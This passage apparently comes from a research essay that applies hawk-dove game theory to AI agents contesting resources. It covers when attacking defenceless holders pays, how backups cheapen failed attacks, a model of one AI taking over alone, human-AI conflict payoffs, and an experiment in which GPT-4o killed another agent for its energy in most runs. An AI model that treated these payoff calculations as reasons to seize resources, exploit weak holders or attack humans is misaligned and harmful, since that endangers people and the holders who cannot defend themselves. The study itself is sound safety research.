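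Wasps that fight over the hosts in which they lay their eggs fit this pattern. According to *Asymmetries affecting aggressive contests between solitary parasitoids*, ownership best predicted the winner when the wasps were similar in size, but larger intruders often dislodged small owners.

Unequal strength can also help owners. Kokko and colleagues' population model divides animals into territory owners and floaters, which have no territory. Strong animals tend to end up as owners. In one example, 94% of owners and 48% of floaters were strong. Floaters challenged owners in about 23% of encounters, compared with 40% when all animals were equally strong.

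But the floaters in this model know only who owns a territory, so they cannot single out weak owners. Software agents might be able to, for instance by scanning for machines with outdated security. A restrained agent that had gained fewer unclaimed resources than its competitors could then be among the easiest targets.

### What a failed attack costs

Grafen defines the cost of losing a fight as the number of offspring an animal could expect if it retreated, minus the number it can expect after fighting and losing. For software, the measure could be future copies, revenue or computing power instead of offspring. By this definition, damage that an agent can undo adds little to the cost of losing.

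Backups could therefore lower C sharply. Suppose an agent would lose 10 in a defeat but can restore nine-tenths of that from a backup. C is then 1, and the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.33. An agent with many copies can also risk one at a time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. With V = 2, each attempt is worth making if the attacker loses less than about 0.1 when it fails, so an owner that repels 95% of attacks is safe only if attackers lose more than that.

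Other losses could raise the threshold. Fighting might destroy hardware, which no backup can restore. If damage to the contested machines reduces their value to the winner from 2 to 1, the threshold for C = 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

An attacker may also lose trade. Let T be the value of its future dealings with the owner and with anyone else who would refuse to deal with it after the attack. It loses T even if it wins, so the threshold becomes

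p > (C + T)/(V + C).

With V = 2, C = 1 and T = 1, this is 0.67. If T is at least V, an intruder gains nothing by attacking, however strong it is. Trade can therefore protect an owner that has no chance of winning a fight, but only if the attacker values the trade and others can tell who attacked.

### Agents with nothing to lose

Grafen's desperado effect also lowers C, the loss from being defeated in a fight, because animals shut out of long-term territories have little to lose. As C approaches zero, so does the chance of winning above which an intruder should attack, and even a much stronger owner no longer deters intruders. Suppose secure ownership raises V from 2 to 8 and a lack of vacancies lowers C from 10 to 2. An intruder should then attack if it has more than a 20% chance of winning.

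The effect applies to any *divisive asymmetry*, Grafen's term for a difference that would leave some individuals on the losing side for the rest of their lives if everyone respected it. Adult size is divisive because the smallest animal would always have to yield. Yielding to older animals is not divisive, since the young can expect to grow old and benefit in turn, but yielding to younger ones is, because the old will never be young again.

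The way agents acquire resources may affect whether they respect ownership. For example, when a data centre gives idle processors to whichever agent has waited longest, every agent has a reason to stay in the queue, but the smallest agent has no such reason if the largest always gets them.

Grafen concludes that Bourgeois can be stable only where no single contest matters very much. Male lions, for example, may settle disputes over a female by ownership because she is only one of the females they might mate with. Grafen expects animals to fight seriously over long-term territories, even at the risk of death.

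Kokko and colleagues reply that desperation also affects owners, who have as much to lose as intruders have to gain, so desperation alone doesn't explain which side will be more aggressive. They add that frequent fights kill floaters, which shortens the survivors' wait for a vacancy and makes patience more worthwhile.

Everyone fought at the start of the model's 1,000 runs, each of which used a random combination of death rates, injury risks and rates of encountering territories. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 runs, and the population continued to fight in 398. In the other 10, owners came to give way to intruders.

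These numbers depend on the ranges from which Kokko and colleagues drew the values, so they don't measure how common respect is in nature. But they suggest that the desperado effect is a serious limitation, not a general refutation. Fighting persisted under the conditions Grafen would expect, where floaters die quickly, owners live long and floaters rarely find a territory.

The reply is weaker for software that can restore itself. In Kokko and colleagues' model, failed attackers die, which leaves fewer competitors for the next vacancy. If they can return from backups, fighting doesn't reduce the number of competitors, so waiting becomes no more attractive.

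### Scarcity and aggression

Models give mixed results on whether scarcity makes agents more aggressive. *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models* (Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the hawk-dove game to animals that feed on a resource. In its simplest model, the value of winning, V, is proportional to the amount of the resource, and the cost of fighting, C, is fixed. If C is 2 and V equals the amount available, half the population are Hawks when the amount is 1, and all are when it exceeds 2. Scarcity reduces aggression in this model because there is less to gain from a fight.

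In their second model, animals can deplete the resource, which then grows back. If few animals die from causes other than fighting and the environment is rich enough, the population can settle in either of two states. With C = 2 and a background death rate of 0.1, these states are all Hawks and about 11% Hawks.

Both states sustain themselves. In the all-Hawk population, fighting kills so many animals that about 2.2 units of the resource remain, which is worth more than the cost of a fight. The more peaceful population is larger and eats the resource down to about 0.2 units, leaving little to fight over. Populations that start out larger and with more Hawks generally end up entirely aggressive.

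In the third model, animals can also feed alone, Hawks steal food from Doves, and fights take time. When the background death rate is low, Doves survive only in the richest environments, where Hawk and Dove numbers rise and fall in cycles. Abundance therefore helps the peaceful strategy in this model, whereas it helps the aggressive one in the first.

A shortage of processors could well make AI agents more aggressive, although scarcity has the opposite effect in the first model, where sparse food is worth less to each animal. The shortage could favour attack by raising V, if each processor became more valuable to the agents that need it. It could also do so by lowering C, because agents that couldn't rent processors elsewhere would lose less by fighting.

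### Power-maximisers and opportunists

A power-maximiser, unlike a Hawk, leaves owners alone as long as attacking them doesn't pay. It differs from a respectful agent when some owners cannot defend themselves. Suppose that a fraction q of holders are defenceless and that an opportunist can recognise them. It behaves like a Bourgeois player except that it robs these holders whenever it meets them as an intruder. It is the intruder in half of its contests, so it earns an extra

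qV/2

per contest. With V = 2 and q = 0.1, it averages 1.1 in a population where everyone else averages 1. It therefore invades for any q above zero, unless something makes these thefts costly, such as punishment by others.

If all agents are equally likely to be defenceless, opportunists keep their 0.1 advantage over Bourgeois players as they become more common, although everyone loses more to theft. Once all agents are opportunists, they average 1, the same as when everyone respected owners, because each loses as much to thieves as it steals. A lone Bourgeois player among them would average 0.9, so no agent can gain by going back to respecting owners on its own.

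The calculation assumes that the opportunist never mistakes a defended holder for a defenceless one. With C = 10, the opportunist loses 4 on average when it attacks an equally strong holder that fights back, so attacking is worthwhile only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the target is defenceless. Suppose it uses a test that detects 95% of defenceless holders but wrongly flags 5% of defended ones. If a tenth of all holders are defenceless, about 68% of those it flags really are, and it gains only slightly on average by attacking them. With a slightly less accurate test, it would lose on average. If C is only 1, the opportunist doesn't need a test, because it gains on average even when it attacks defended holders.

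Weak holders might therefore protect themselves by appearing strong. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled animals with features, such as manes, that make them look larger without helping them fight. They found that such bluffing often spreads if others can't detect it. It can persist even where animals could evolve the ability to detect it, particularly when injuries are serious, because an animal that sees through the bluff gets into fights that others avoid. An undefended server with convincing signs of protection might benefit in the same way, but only until it became easy to probe.

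### Mistakes and untested defences

Agents can also fight because they misjudge who is stronger or who owns a resource. In another model by Maynard Smith and Parker, animals misjudge relative size a third of the time, and the larger one always wins a fight. Fighting opponents that look smaller and yielding to those that look larger is still stable when the harm from an injury is between about a fifth of the resource's value and 18 times that value. This result may not apply to mistakes about ownership, because ownership, unlike size, doesn't help an agent predict whether it will win.

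Occasional mistakes may make a convention more robust. As *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* explains, animals that all follow a convention normally never fight. Selection therefore has no effect on how they would fight, and this behaviour can change at random until a mistake or a rule-breaker causes a fight. If the two sides differ in strength or in what they stand to gain, such fights can leave only one stable convention, in which the side that is weaker or has less to gain retreats.

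Agents that had been at peace for a long time might similarly stop spending on security. More holders would then be defenceless, which would raise q and the opportunist's profits. A long peace could therefore make a population easier to invade, unless its members kept testing their defences.

### When one agent can end the contest

These models assume that agents meet repeatedly and that no single fight decides the future of the whole population. An agent that could permanently disable all its rivals would not need a strategy that does well on average over many contests. The potential gain would also make attacking worthwhile at a lower chance of winning. With C = 10 and V = 1,000, an agent should attack if that chance exceeds 1%.

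In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine when this could happen. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. The *polarity problem*, as they define it, is to calculate the probability that one such system ends up shaping the future alone, given that at least one exists. Their model depends on the time the first system needs to prepare an attack (AT), the time the second needs to prepare a defence (DT) and the second system's lag behind the first (LT). The first system wins outright if

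AT < LT + DT.

For example, suppose an attack takes six weeks to prepare and a defence takes three. If the second system is two weeks behind, its defence is ready after five weeks and it survives. If it is four weeks behind, it needs seven weeks and the attack comes first. The defender's preparation time must therefore be shorter than the attacker's by more than the defender's delay. The time each system takes to become capable of attack or defence does not matter if it is the same for both.

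Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate the first system's chance of winning outright when the durations are uncertain. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, in any unit of time, that chance is only about 0.3%. With averages of 60, 6 and 3, the first system is almost certain to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose these figures as illustrations, but they argue provisionally that the lag and the defence time will probably both exceed the attack time. Either condition would be enough for the first system to win.

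Part of their case comes from cybersecurity, where research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender then has a 1% chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. The balance may shift as both sides invest more, because a defender that finds and repairs nearly every flaw leaves little to exploit. More competition to build AI could also help defenders by shortening the lag between the first system and the second.

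Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humanity would probably be safer with several surviving systems. If 10% of systems have values aligned with ours, a single winner has only a 10% chance of being aligned, while a large surviving population would probably include some aligned members. Agents that respect others' holdings have worse prospects. In the model, the first system wins by attacking everyone else, so the winner cannot be an agent of this kind. A first system that respected others' holdings would not attack, but it might then have to defend itself against the second.

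### Attack and defence in space

If defence is easier than attack in space, established colonies can keep what they have claimed even when their neighbours want it. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the probability of this at about 80%, and also wanted safeguards for cases where defence is too weak or its strength is not yet known.

The reader gives no calculation for the 80%. A defending colony can draw on the resources of an entire star system, while an attacker has to bring or build its weapons far from home. But an attacker travelling at close to the speed of light gives little warning and can choose where to strike. The reader also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy whatever it reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, ordinary defences would not help.

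Strong defences would also increase the penalty for restraint in expansion, because the first colonists to reach a galaxy could keep it permanently.

### Measuring the missing quantities

Evidence about attack and defence in space will have to come mainly from engineering and physics, but researchers could already study attack and defence in software. They could give agents opportunities to take one another's resources in a closed test environment, and vary the chance of success (p), the availability of backups and the value of future trade. Power-maximisers should start to attack as p passes the threshold, while agents with a strict rule against theft should not attack at any value of p.

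Such tests would need to record the opportunities that agents decline as well as the attacks they make. Kokko and colleagues criticise studies of animals for counting only fights. One study of cichlid fish excluded the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting. For software agents, the most revealing encounters are those in which an agent finds a defenceless holder and expects no penalty for robbing it.

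Outside the laboratory, security teams could estimate what fraction of valuable systems are defenceless and how much attackers lose when an intrusion fails. They could also compare how long AI systems take to exploit a newly discovered flaw with how long defenders take to repair it. If exploit times fell faster than repair times, holders would become more exposed even if the agents' values stayed the same.

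## Whether third parties can protect holders who cannot defend themselves

Opportunists look for holders that would lose every fight, but such holders may still keep their resources if someone else punishes thieves. Courts and police do this for people. For software agents, the enforcer might be a cloud provider that closes a thief's account, a developer that withdraws the thief, or a group of other agents that refuse to deal with it.

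### When punishment deters theft

Suppose an agent can seize a resource worth V from a defenceless holder, and others detect and punish the theft with probability d, at a cost of F to the thief. The theft is worth V − dF on average, so it fails to pay when

dF > V.

With V = 2 and d = 0.25, the penalty F must exceed 8 to deter theft. If the enforcer also returns the resource to its holder, the thief keeps it only when it escapes detection, so any penalty above 6 is enough.

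Without punishment, an opportunist that robs the one holder in ten who is defenceless averages 1.1 per contest, compared with 1 for everyone else. With punishment at d = 0.25 and F = 12, it loses an average of 1 per theft, and its overall average drops to 0.95 per contest.

The penalty cannot exceed what the thief has to lose, so an agent with only 5 at stake will steal unless the chance of punishment is above 40%. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) similarly argues that threatening an AI system with legal penalties adds nothing if the system already expects people to shut it down. As with Grafen's desperado effect, an agent without property or prospects has little to lose from a penalty.

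### Who pays for enforcement

Punishing a thief uses up the punisher's resources but benefits everyone who owns anything. Suppose that driving off a thief takes 3 units of resources and is worth 1 unit to each of ten agents. The group gains 10 units for the 3 it uses, but an agent that acts alone loses 2. If all ten contribute equally, each gives 0.3 units and has a net gain of 0.7, but an agent that contributes nothing gains 1 as long as the others still act. The group could punish agents that don't contribute, but that also takes resources, so each agent again has a reason to leave it to the others.

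Enforcement can be unreliable even when an agent would benefit from acting alone. Suppose two agents each gain 2 if either drives off a thief, but the effort takes 1 from an agent who acts alone, or half that from each if both act. Each agent does best by acting only if the other won't. A population of such agents settles at two-thirds helpers and one-third idlers, so nobody acts in one case out of nine.

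A central enforcer can fund protection for weak holders by making everyone pay. A cloud provider, for example, can spend part of every customer's fee on security. Weak holders then depend on the provider's willingness to protect them, and it may be least willing when the thief is its largest customer.

### Groups that expel Hawks

Agents that are too weak to resist alone may be able to do it together. In *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, Chen and colleagues extend the hawk-dove game to groups of N players, drawn at random from a large population. In the first version of their model, Doves leave if any Hawk is present. The Hawks then fight over a resource worth R. If there are n of them, each averages

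(R − (n − 1)c)/n,

where c is the cost of an injury. If there are no Hawks, each Dove gets R/N.

Doves die out if c is below R/(N − 1) and coexist with Hawks if it is above. With R = 1, the critical cost is 1 for two players but only 0.25 for five, because a Hawk in a larger group has more Hawks to fight. But the surviving Doves get very little. With five players and c = 0.5, the population settles at about two-fifths Doves, and a Dove gets a share only when the other four players are also Doves, which happens about 3% of the time.

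In the second version, the Doves drive out the Hawks if they make up at least a certain fraction of the group. Otherwise they retreat, as before. The Doves lose a fixed amount for each Hawk they expel, and they share the total loss and the resource equally. If the resource is worth 1 and the loss is 0.2 per Hawk, three Doves that expel two Hawks keep 0.2 each, the same as in a group of five Doves.

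For groups of five and R = 1, the outcomes are:

| Doves needed to expel the Hawks | Cost of injury to Hawks (c) | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| No number is enough | Below 0.25 | All Hawks |
| No number is enough | Above 0.25 | A mixture |
| Two, three or four | Below 0.25 | All Hawks or all Doves, depending on the start |
| Two, three or four | Moderately above 0.25 | A mixture or all Doves, depending on the start |
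| Two, three or four | High enough | All Doves |
| One | Any, if expelling a Hawk costs 0.2 | All Doves |

The minimum c for Doves to win from every starting point depends on how many Doves it takes to expel the Hawks and how much the Doves lose by doing so. If four or fewer Doves are enough, a population of Doves is always stable, because a lone Hawk meets four Doves, is expelled and gets nothing.

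Doves can take over only if they start out common enough. Suppose it takes three Doves to expel a Hawk and c is 0.2. If expelling a Hawk costs 0.2, the payoffs imply that Doves take over when they start above about 41% of the population and die out below that. If it costs 0.5, the threshold rises to about 63%. Developers who want agents to protect one another would therefore do better to release many such agents at once than to add them gradually to an aggressive population.

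In the model, every Dove pays its part of the cost of expelling a Hawk. When four Doves expel one Hawk and split a cost of 0.2, each keeps 0.2. If one of them refused to pay but still took its share of the resource, it would keep 0.25 and the others about 0.18. Doves that don't pay could then spread until too few paying Doves were left to expel anyone. The Doves also divide the resource among themselves regardless of who held it first, so they resemble users defending a shared computing cluster more than neighbours defending one agent's property.

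### Agents that protect only their own group

*Comments on evolution of cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003) adds a strategy called Cooperator to the hawk-dove game. Cooperators share with members of their own group and fight everyone else. In the simulations, the resource is worth 12 and each participant in a fight loses 4, so Hawks average 2 each when they fight one another and can take over a population of Doves.

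If Cooperators can recognise one another at no cost, a single group of them always does better than Hawks. They do equally well against outsiders and avoid fighting among themselves. If recognition costs l in every contest and a fight costs each side h, Cooperators do better than Hawks only when

(number of Cooperators)/(number of Hawks) > l/(h − l).

This assumes that the Doves have already died out. With h = 4, Cooperators need to be more than a quarter of the remaining population if l = 1, and more than half if l = 2. A small group of Cooperators therefore can't invade an established population of Hawks.

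The starting numbers of Hawks and Cooperators also affected the outcome of the simulations, each of which began with 9,200 Doves in a population of 10,000. Sobkowicz ran two simulations that differed only in those numbers, both with a recognition cost of 1.5. The run that began with 300 Hawks ended with only Hawks, while the run that began with 170 ended with about 6,100 Hawks and about 3,900 Cooperators in two groups.

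The model assumes that Cooperators always identify their own group correctly, and Sobkowicz leaves mimicry for later work. A Hawk that could fake the group's label would take all 12 from a Cooperator that meant to share. Cryptographic signatures could make membership hard for software agents to fake, but they only identify an agent and don't prevent a genuine member from stealing.

Cooperators also do not protect peaceful outsiders. A Cooperator takes the whole resource from a Dove, and the Doves disappeared in nearly every simulation. Members of a group can therefore have a secure peace among themselves while robbing everyone else.

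### Trade as an alternative to conquest

Humans could one day be among the holders who can't defend themselves. Salib and Goldstein model a conflict between humans and unaligned AI systems. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which might win a conflict but could also lose it. Under current law such systems are property, so their owners may shut them down or retrain them. The systems have reason to resist, and humans have reason to expect resistance. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

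| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up with less if they both attack than if neither does. The result depends on several assumptions, including that it is better to attack than to be attacked and that all AI systems act as one player.

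A legal right not to be deleted might not solve the problem, because it benefits AI systems only at humans' expense. Suppose that a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. AI systems would prefer obeying to attacking only if humans gave them more than 1,000. Humans would then have less than 2,999 left, so they would do better to leave the systems alone and get 3,000, but systems left alone would attack.

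Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system might then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make whichever side broke the agreement pay. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading can continue as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

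This calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades required. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. Trade would have to be worth more than 5 per round to be better than attacking. The proposal therefore works best for patient agents with a lot to trade.

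Contract rights also don't eliminate the equilibrium in which both sides attack. They turn the prisoner's dilemma into a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side does best by cooperating only if it expects the other to cooperate. If peaceful trade would eventually bring each side a payoff of 6,000, a side should still attack if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If the payoff would be 10,000, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above five in six. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights early would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

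### Why avoiding war may not protect the weak

Defenders of AI rights often argue that war usually uses up more resources than trade, so rational agents with different goals should prefer a bargain. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that.

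The same reasoning offers much less to a weak holder. If one side has a 95% chance of winning a war, it can expect to end up with 76% of the resources, and the other side with 4%. Both still prefer peace, but the stronger side will accept no less than 76%. A weaker side that began with half of everything would have to give up more than half of its holdings to avoid war. Critics of the argument call such a bargain extortion. They add that secret theft involves no bargain, because the thief never announces a threat.

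Trade can protect a weaker side that has something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people suppose, because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 to do a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to save its chips for more valuable work.

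They accept that trade fails to protect humans if the system is short of something humans need to live. A system short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply than to leave some for people. Trade also fails to protect humans from a system so powerful that it has no use for their labour and could defeat them with almost no effort or loss.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) gives a reason to respect weak holders that doesn't depend on their labour. If powerful agents seize one owner's property, the other owners worry that they will be next. They stop investing, so even the agents that took part in the seizure find less to buy.

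His main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution to take that wealth, and could easily defeat Alaska in a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that taking it would destroy trust in property everywhere. By the same reasoning, AI systems that owned property would have something to lose by seizing human property, even if humans did no useful work and lived entirely on income from what they owned.

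Assadi also points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and eliminated private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. A civil war also contributed to the collapse. We can learn little from this case about the safety of weak minorities, because the policy threatened almost every owner in the country.

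### Property rights for the strong alone

Powerful agents could respect one another's property and take everyone else's. As long as the group's boundary was clear and fixed, no member would have to fear being the next target. This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument, and Sobkowicz's Cooperators show that such an arrangement can sustain itself.

Suppose nine strong agents and one weak one each hold 10 units. If the strong agents divide the weak one's holdings, each gains about 1.1 units. Leaving aside any lost trade, each comes out ahead on average unless the theft raises its own risk of losing its 10 units by more than about 11 percentage points. If the weak agent holds only 1 unit, an increase of about 1 point would deter them. An agent whose share has shrunk because its rivals grew faster without theft may therefore be a less tempting target.

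Assadi considers three rules that could replace general property rights. One would protect only a single superintelligent system, which would have no other agents to reassure. He thinks this would require a very rapid takeoff, in which AI systems improved their own software without needing more chips, and he puts the chance of that at 5–10%. If AI systems instead gain power gradually, they will work within human institutions for a long time and come to depend on them.

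Another rule would protect only agents that are exceptionally good at coordinating. Assadi replies that even fully rational agents can fail to reach agreements, because they have private information and can't always bind their future selves. If they jointly built a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, one party could hide a back door in it. He adds that differences in skill don't usually lead to theft when everyone shares a legal system. For example, Amazon doesn't seize ice cream from beach vendors, although it is far better organised than they are.

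The last rule would protect all AI systems and no humans. Assadi doubts that a conflict would naturally divide AI systems from humans, since groups containing both could form just as easily. He argues that denying AI systems rights would itself create that division by giving them a common grievance against humans.

This reply seems weaker than the other two. An AI system that expected newer models to overtake it would have good reason to worry about a rule that protected only the most capable agents, since it could lose its own protection. It would have no such worry about a rule that protected all AI systems but not humans, because it would never become human. Like Grafen's divisive asymmetries, this boundary would be dangerous because the agents on the losing side could never expect to change places.

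Historical cases suggest that the harm to those who exclude a group depends on the group's ties to everyone else. Assadi argues that the US government harmed its own interests by removing the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers, which worsened later wars. But he doesn't claim that the removal made white Americans' property less secure, so powerful owners seem to have been able to rob outsiders without much fear of one another.

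When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent, it also harmed people it had not targeted. In a passage that Salib and Goldstein quote, the historian Pieter Emmer describes how people who had lent money to the victims could not recover it, and how foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general.

Humans would be better protected if their position resembled that of the Portuguese merchants. An AI system that had lent money to a human-owned company, or rented processors from one, could lose if another system seized that company. For this reason, Assadi's view that gradual integration would make humans safer is plausible. He also accepts that a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems would be more likely to take what humans had if it encountered them suddenly.

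### Testing whether fear spreads

Researchers could test the main disagreement by letting agents invest, trade and vote on whether to seize the holdings of a weak minority. In some trials, the same agents would always be weak and visibly labelled. In others, any agent might become weak in a later round. If Assadi is right, the strong agents should invest less after a seizure even when the labels are permanent. If they cut back only when they might become weak themselves, powerful agents could exclude a fixed group from protection with little loss of investment.

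The trials should also let agents spend their own resources to punish thieves, since a rule against theft protects no one if every agent waits for another to enforce it. Outside the laboratory, economists could track what fraction of the property managed by AI agents depends on contracts with people, and how that fraction changes as the agents become more capable.

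## What populations of language-model agents have done in experiments

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment with AI agents that bear on the question. In the first kind, agents that earn more become more common, so the results show which strategies take over a population. The second kind records what agents do in a given situation, which shows how inclined they are to share or attack, but not whether such agents would last. Most of the agents run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

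Agents can be inclined to behave in ways that selection does not favour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by the same factor. As the payoffs grew, the five language models became more cooperative on average, mainly because of GPT and Grok. In a mathematical model of selection in a finite population, however, larger payoffs made defection more dominant. The paper treats this contrast as descriptive, because the language models stayed fixed while rules competed in the mathematical model.

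### Selection among selfish and collective agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied selection to a population of 512 simulated users. They first had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games. Half of the instructions were "Collective" and asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "prosocial", while the "Selfish" half used words such as "opportunistic". Each model described its strategies in plain language and then turned them into short programs. Each combination of model, instruction type and game had 512 strategies, for a total of 9,216.

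Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each agent either cooperates or defects, and its only information is how many agents cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods:** Contributing costs an agent 1 unit and produces 2, which the whole group shares equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.
- **Collective risk:** Everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes 1 each. Otherwise the contributions are wasted.
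- **Common pool:** Agents harvest a stock that grows back, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone cooperates, the stock never declines. If everyone defects in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

Each simulated user starts with one of the models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, the users' agents play four games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at another user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earned the same, rising to at most 73% if the other user earned more. Occasional random changes keep every combination available.

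Willis and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Selfish users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 4 | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| **Public goods** | 64 | 11% | 89% | 4% |
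| **Collective risk** | 4 | 18% | 82% | 57% |
| **Collective risk** | 64 | 9% | 91% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 4 | 56% | 44% | 91% |
| **Common pool** | 64 | 19% | 81% | 15% |

Selfish users were the majority in all three games when groups were large. GPT with the Selfish instruction made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, Selfish Claude made up 38% and Selfish GPT 29%.

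Collective users did better in groups of four, but selection rarely favoured them. Without selection, the random changes would produce an average of 50% Collective users over many runs. The 56% in the common pool game is only slightly higher, and the 40% in the public goods game is lower.

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference between group sizes to selection between groups. If half of all users are Collective, about one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of Collective users. Such a group earns a lot, so others copy its members. A group of 64 would almost never be all Collective. Defectors also do more visible damage in a small group. In the common pool game, one defector in a group of four reduces the next round's stock by about 16%, compared with less than 1% in a group of 64.

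Agents with the Selfish instruction did not always behave destructively. In the common pool game with groups of four, 43% of users ended up with Collective Gemini and 41% with Selfish Gemini, yet welfare was 91%. Gemini's strategies did well in these groups whatever the mix of instructions. An agent that pursues only its own interest may hold back when overharvesting would soon hurt it too.

These results support the view that selection works against restraint when many anonymous agents share a resource. They provide much less evidence about respect for holdings, because nobody owns the pool and no agent can take another's harvest. The agents also can't talk, build reputations or punish one another. Willis and colleagues mention a real case with the same structure, in which programs gathering training data for AI models didn't break into small code-hosting websites, which were open to visitors,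 but sent so many requests that some of the sites went down.

The simulation also leaves out reasons people might not copy a more profitable agent, such as loyalty to a brand or the cost of switching. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, but larger groups were riskier throughout. They present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts.

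### Selection in pairs

Cooperation had better prospects in earlier experiments with two-player games. Willis and others studied a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat over many rounds, using ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They applied selection through a *Moran process*, which keeps the population the same size. At each step, a copy of one agent, usually a successful one, replaces another agent.

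*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the test with four newer models and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations. Vallinder and Hughes also let strategies evolve in small populations, where agents played in pairs and could use reputations to decide whom to treat well.

Reciprocity is easier in pairs. If one agent defects, the other can defect in return and harm only the defector. In a group of 64, an agent that stops contributing in response to a defector harms everyone else too. Theft from a known holder is more like the two-player case, since the victim can retaliate against the thief. The poor results for large groups may therefore not apply to respect for holdings. But the prisoner's dilemma has no owner or intruder, so cooperation in it doesn't show that agents would respect ownership.

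*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) selected agents by survival instead of by copying. Its simulation starts with eight language-model agents of different moral types, each with 20 health points, and some types die out. Lifespans changed when resources were scarcer, when agents had fewer chances to communicate, and when they could not see one another's moral type. With only eight agents, a type can easily disappear by chance, so a single run is weak evidence about which types selection favours.

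### Rules for a shared resource

Agents can also limit overuse by making rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues gave language-model agents a shared fishery. In each round, the agents decided how hard to fish and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They also proposed rules for the group and voted on them. Nobody told them how their choices translated into payoffs. A run ended when the fish ran out, any agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

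Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. When agents neither voted on a rule nor learned how their peers were doing, the fishery lasted about 16 rounds on average, versus about 21 in the comparison runs. Learning about peers without voting raised the average only to just under 18 rounds. Groups that voted but learned nothing about their peers lasted about 38 rounds when the agents started out selfish, and sometimes outlasted groups that did both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who see others' results may imitate whoever is winning in the short term.

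When fish grew back quickly, agents run by smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved if they had started with altruistic beliefs. When fish grew back slowly, altruistic beliefs helped agents run by larger models last longer. How much an agent can safely hold back therefore depends on how fast the resource recovers.

Gupta and colleagues also simulated agents that followed fixed rules instead of consulting a language model. Cooperation broke down sooner when the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. This agrees with the theory that enforcement can protect a resource when individual agents would gain by taking more.

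A limit on each agent's catch reserves the remaining fish for others, so the experiment resembles ownership more closely than an unregulated pool does. But the language-model agents did not copy one another's strategies, and successful agents did not multiply, so the results show that rules can change how a given group behaves but not that rule-abiding agents would spread. There were also only ten runs per condition.

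### Whether agents attack

In one test from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there is no food. Staying still uses 1 unit per step and moving uses 2. An agent dies when its energy runs out. It can kill the other agent and take its energy, or give away some of its own. Masumori and Ikegami did not tell the agents to survive.

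| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
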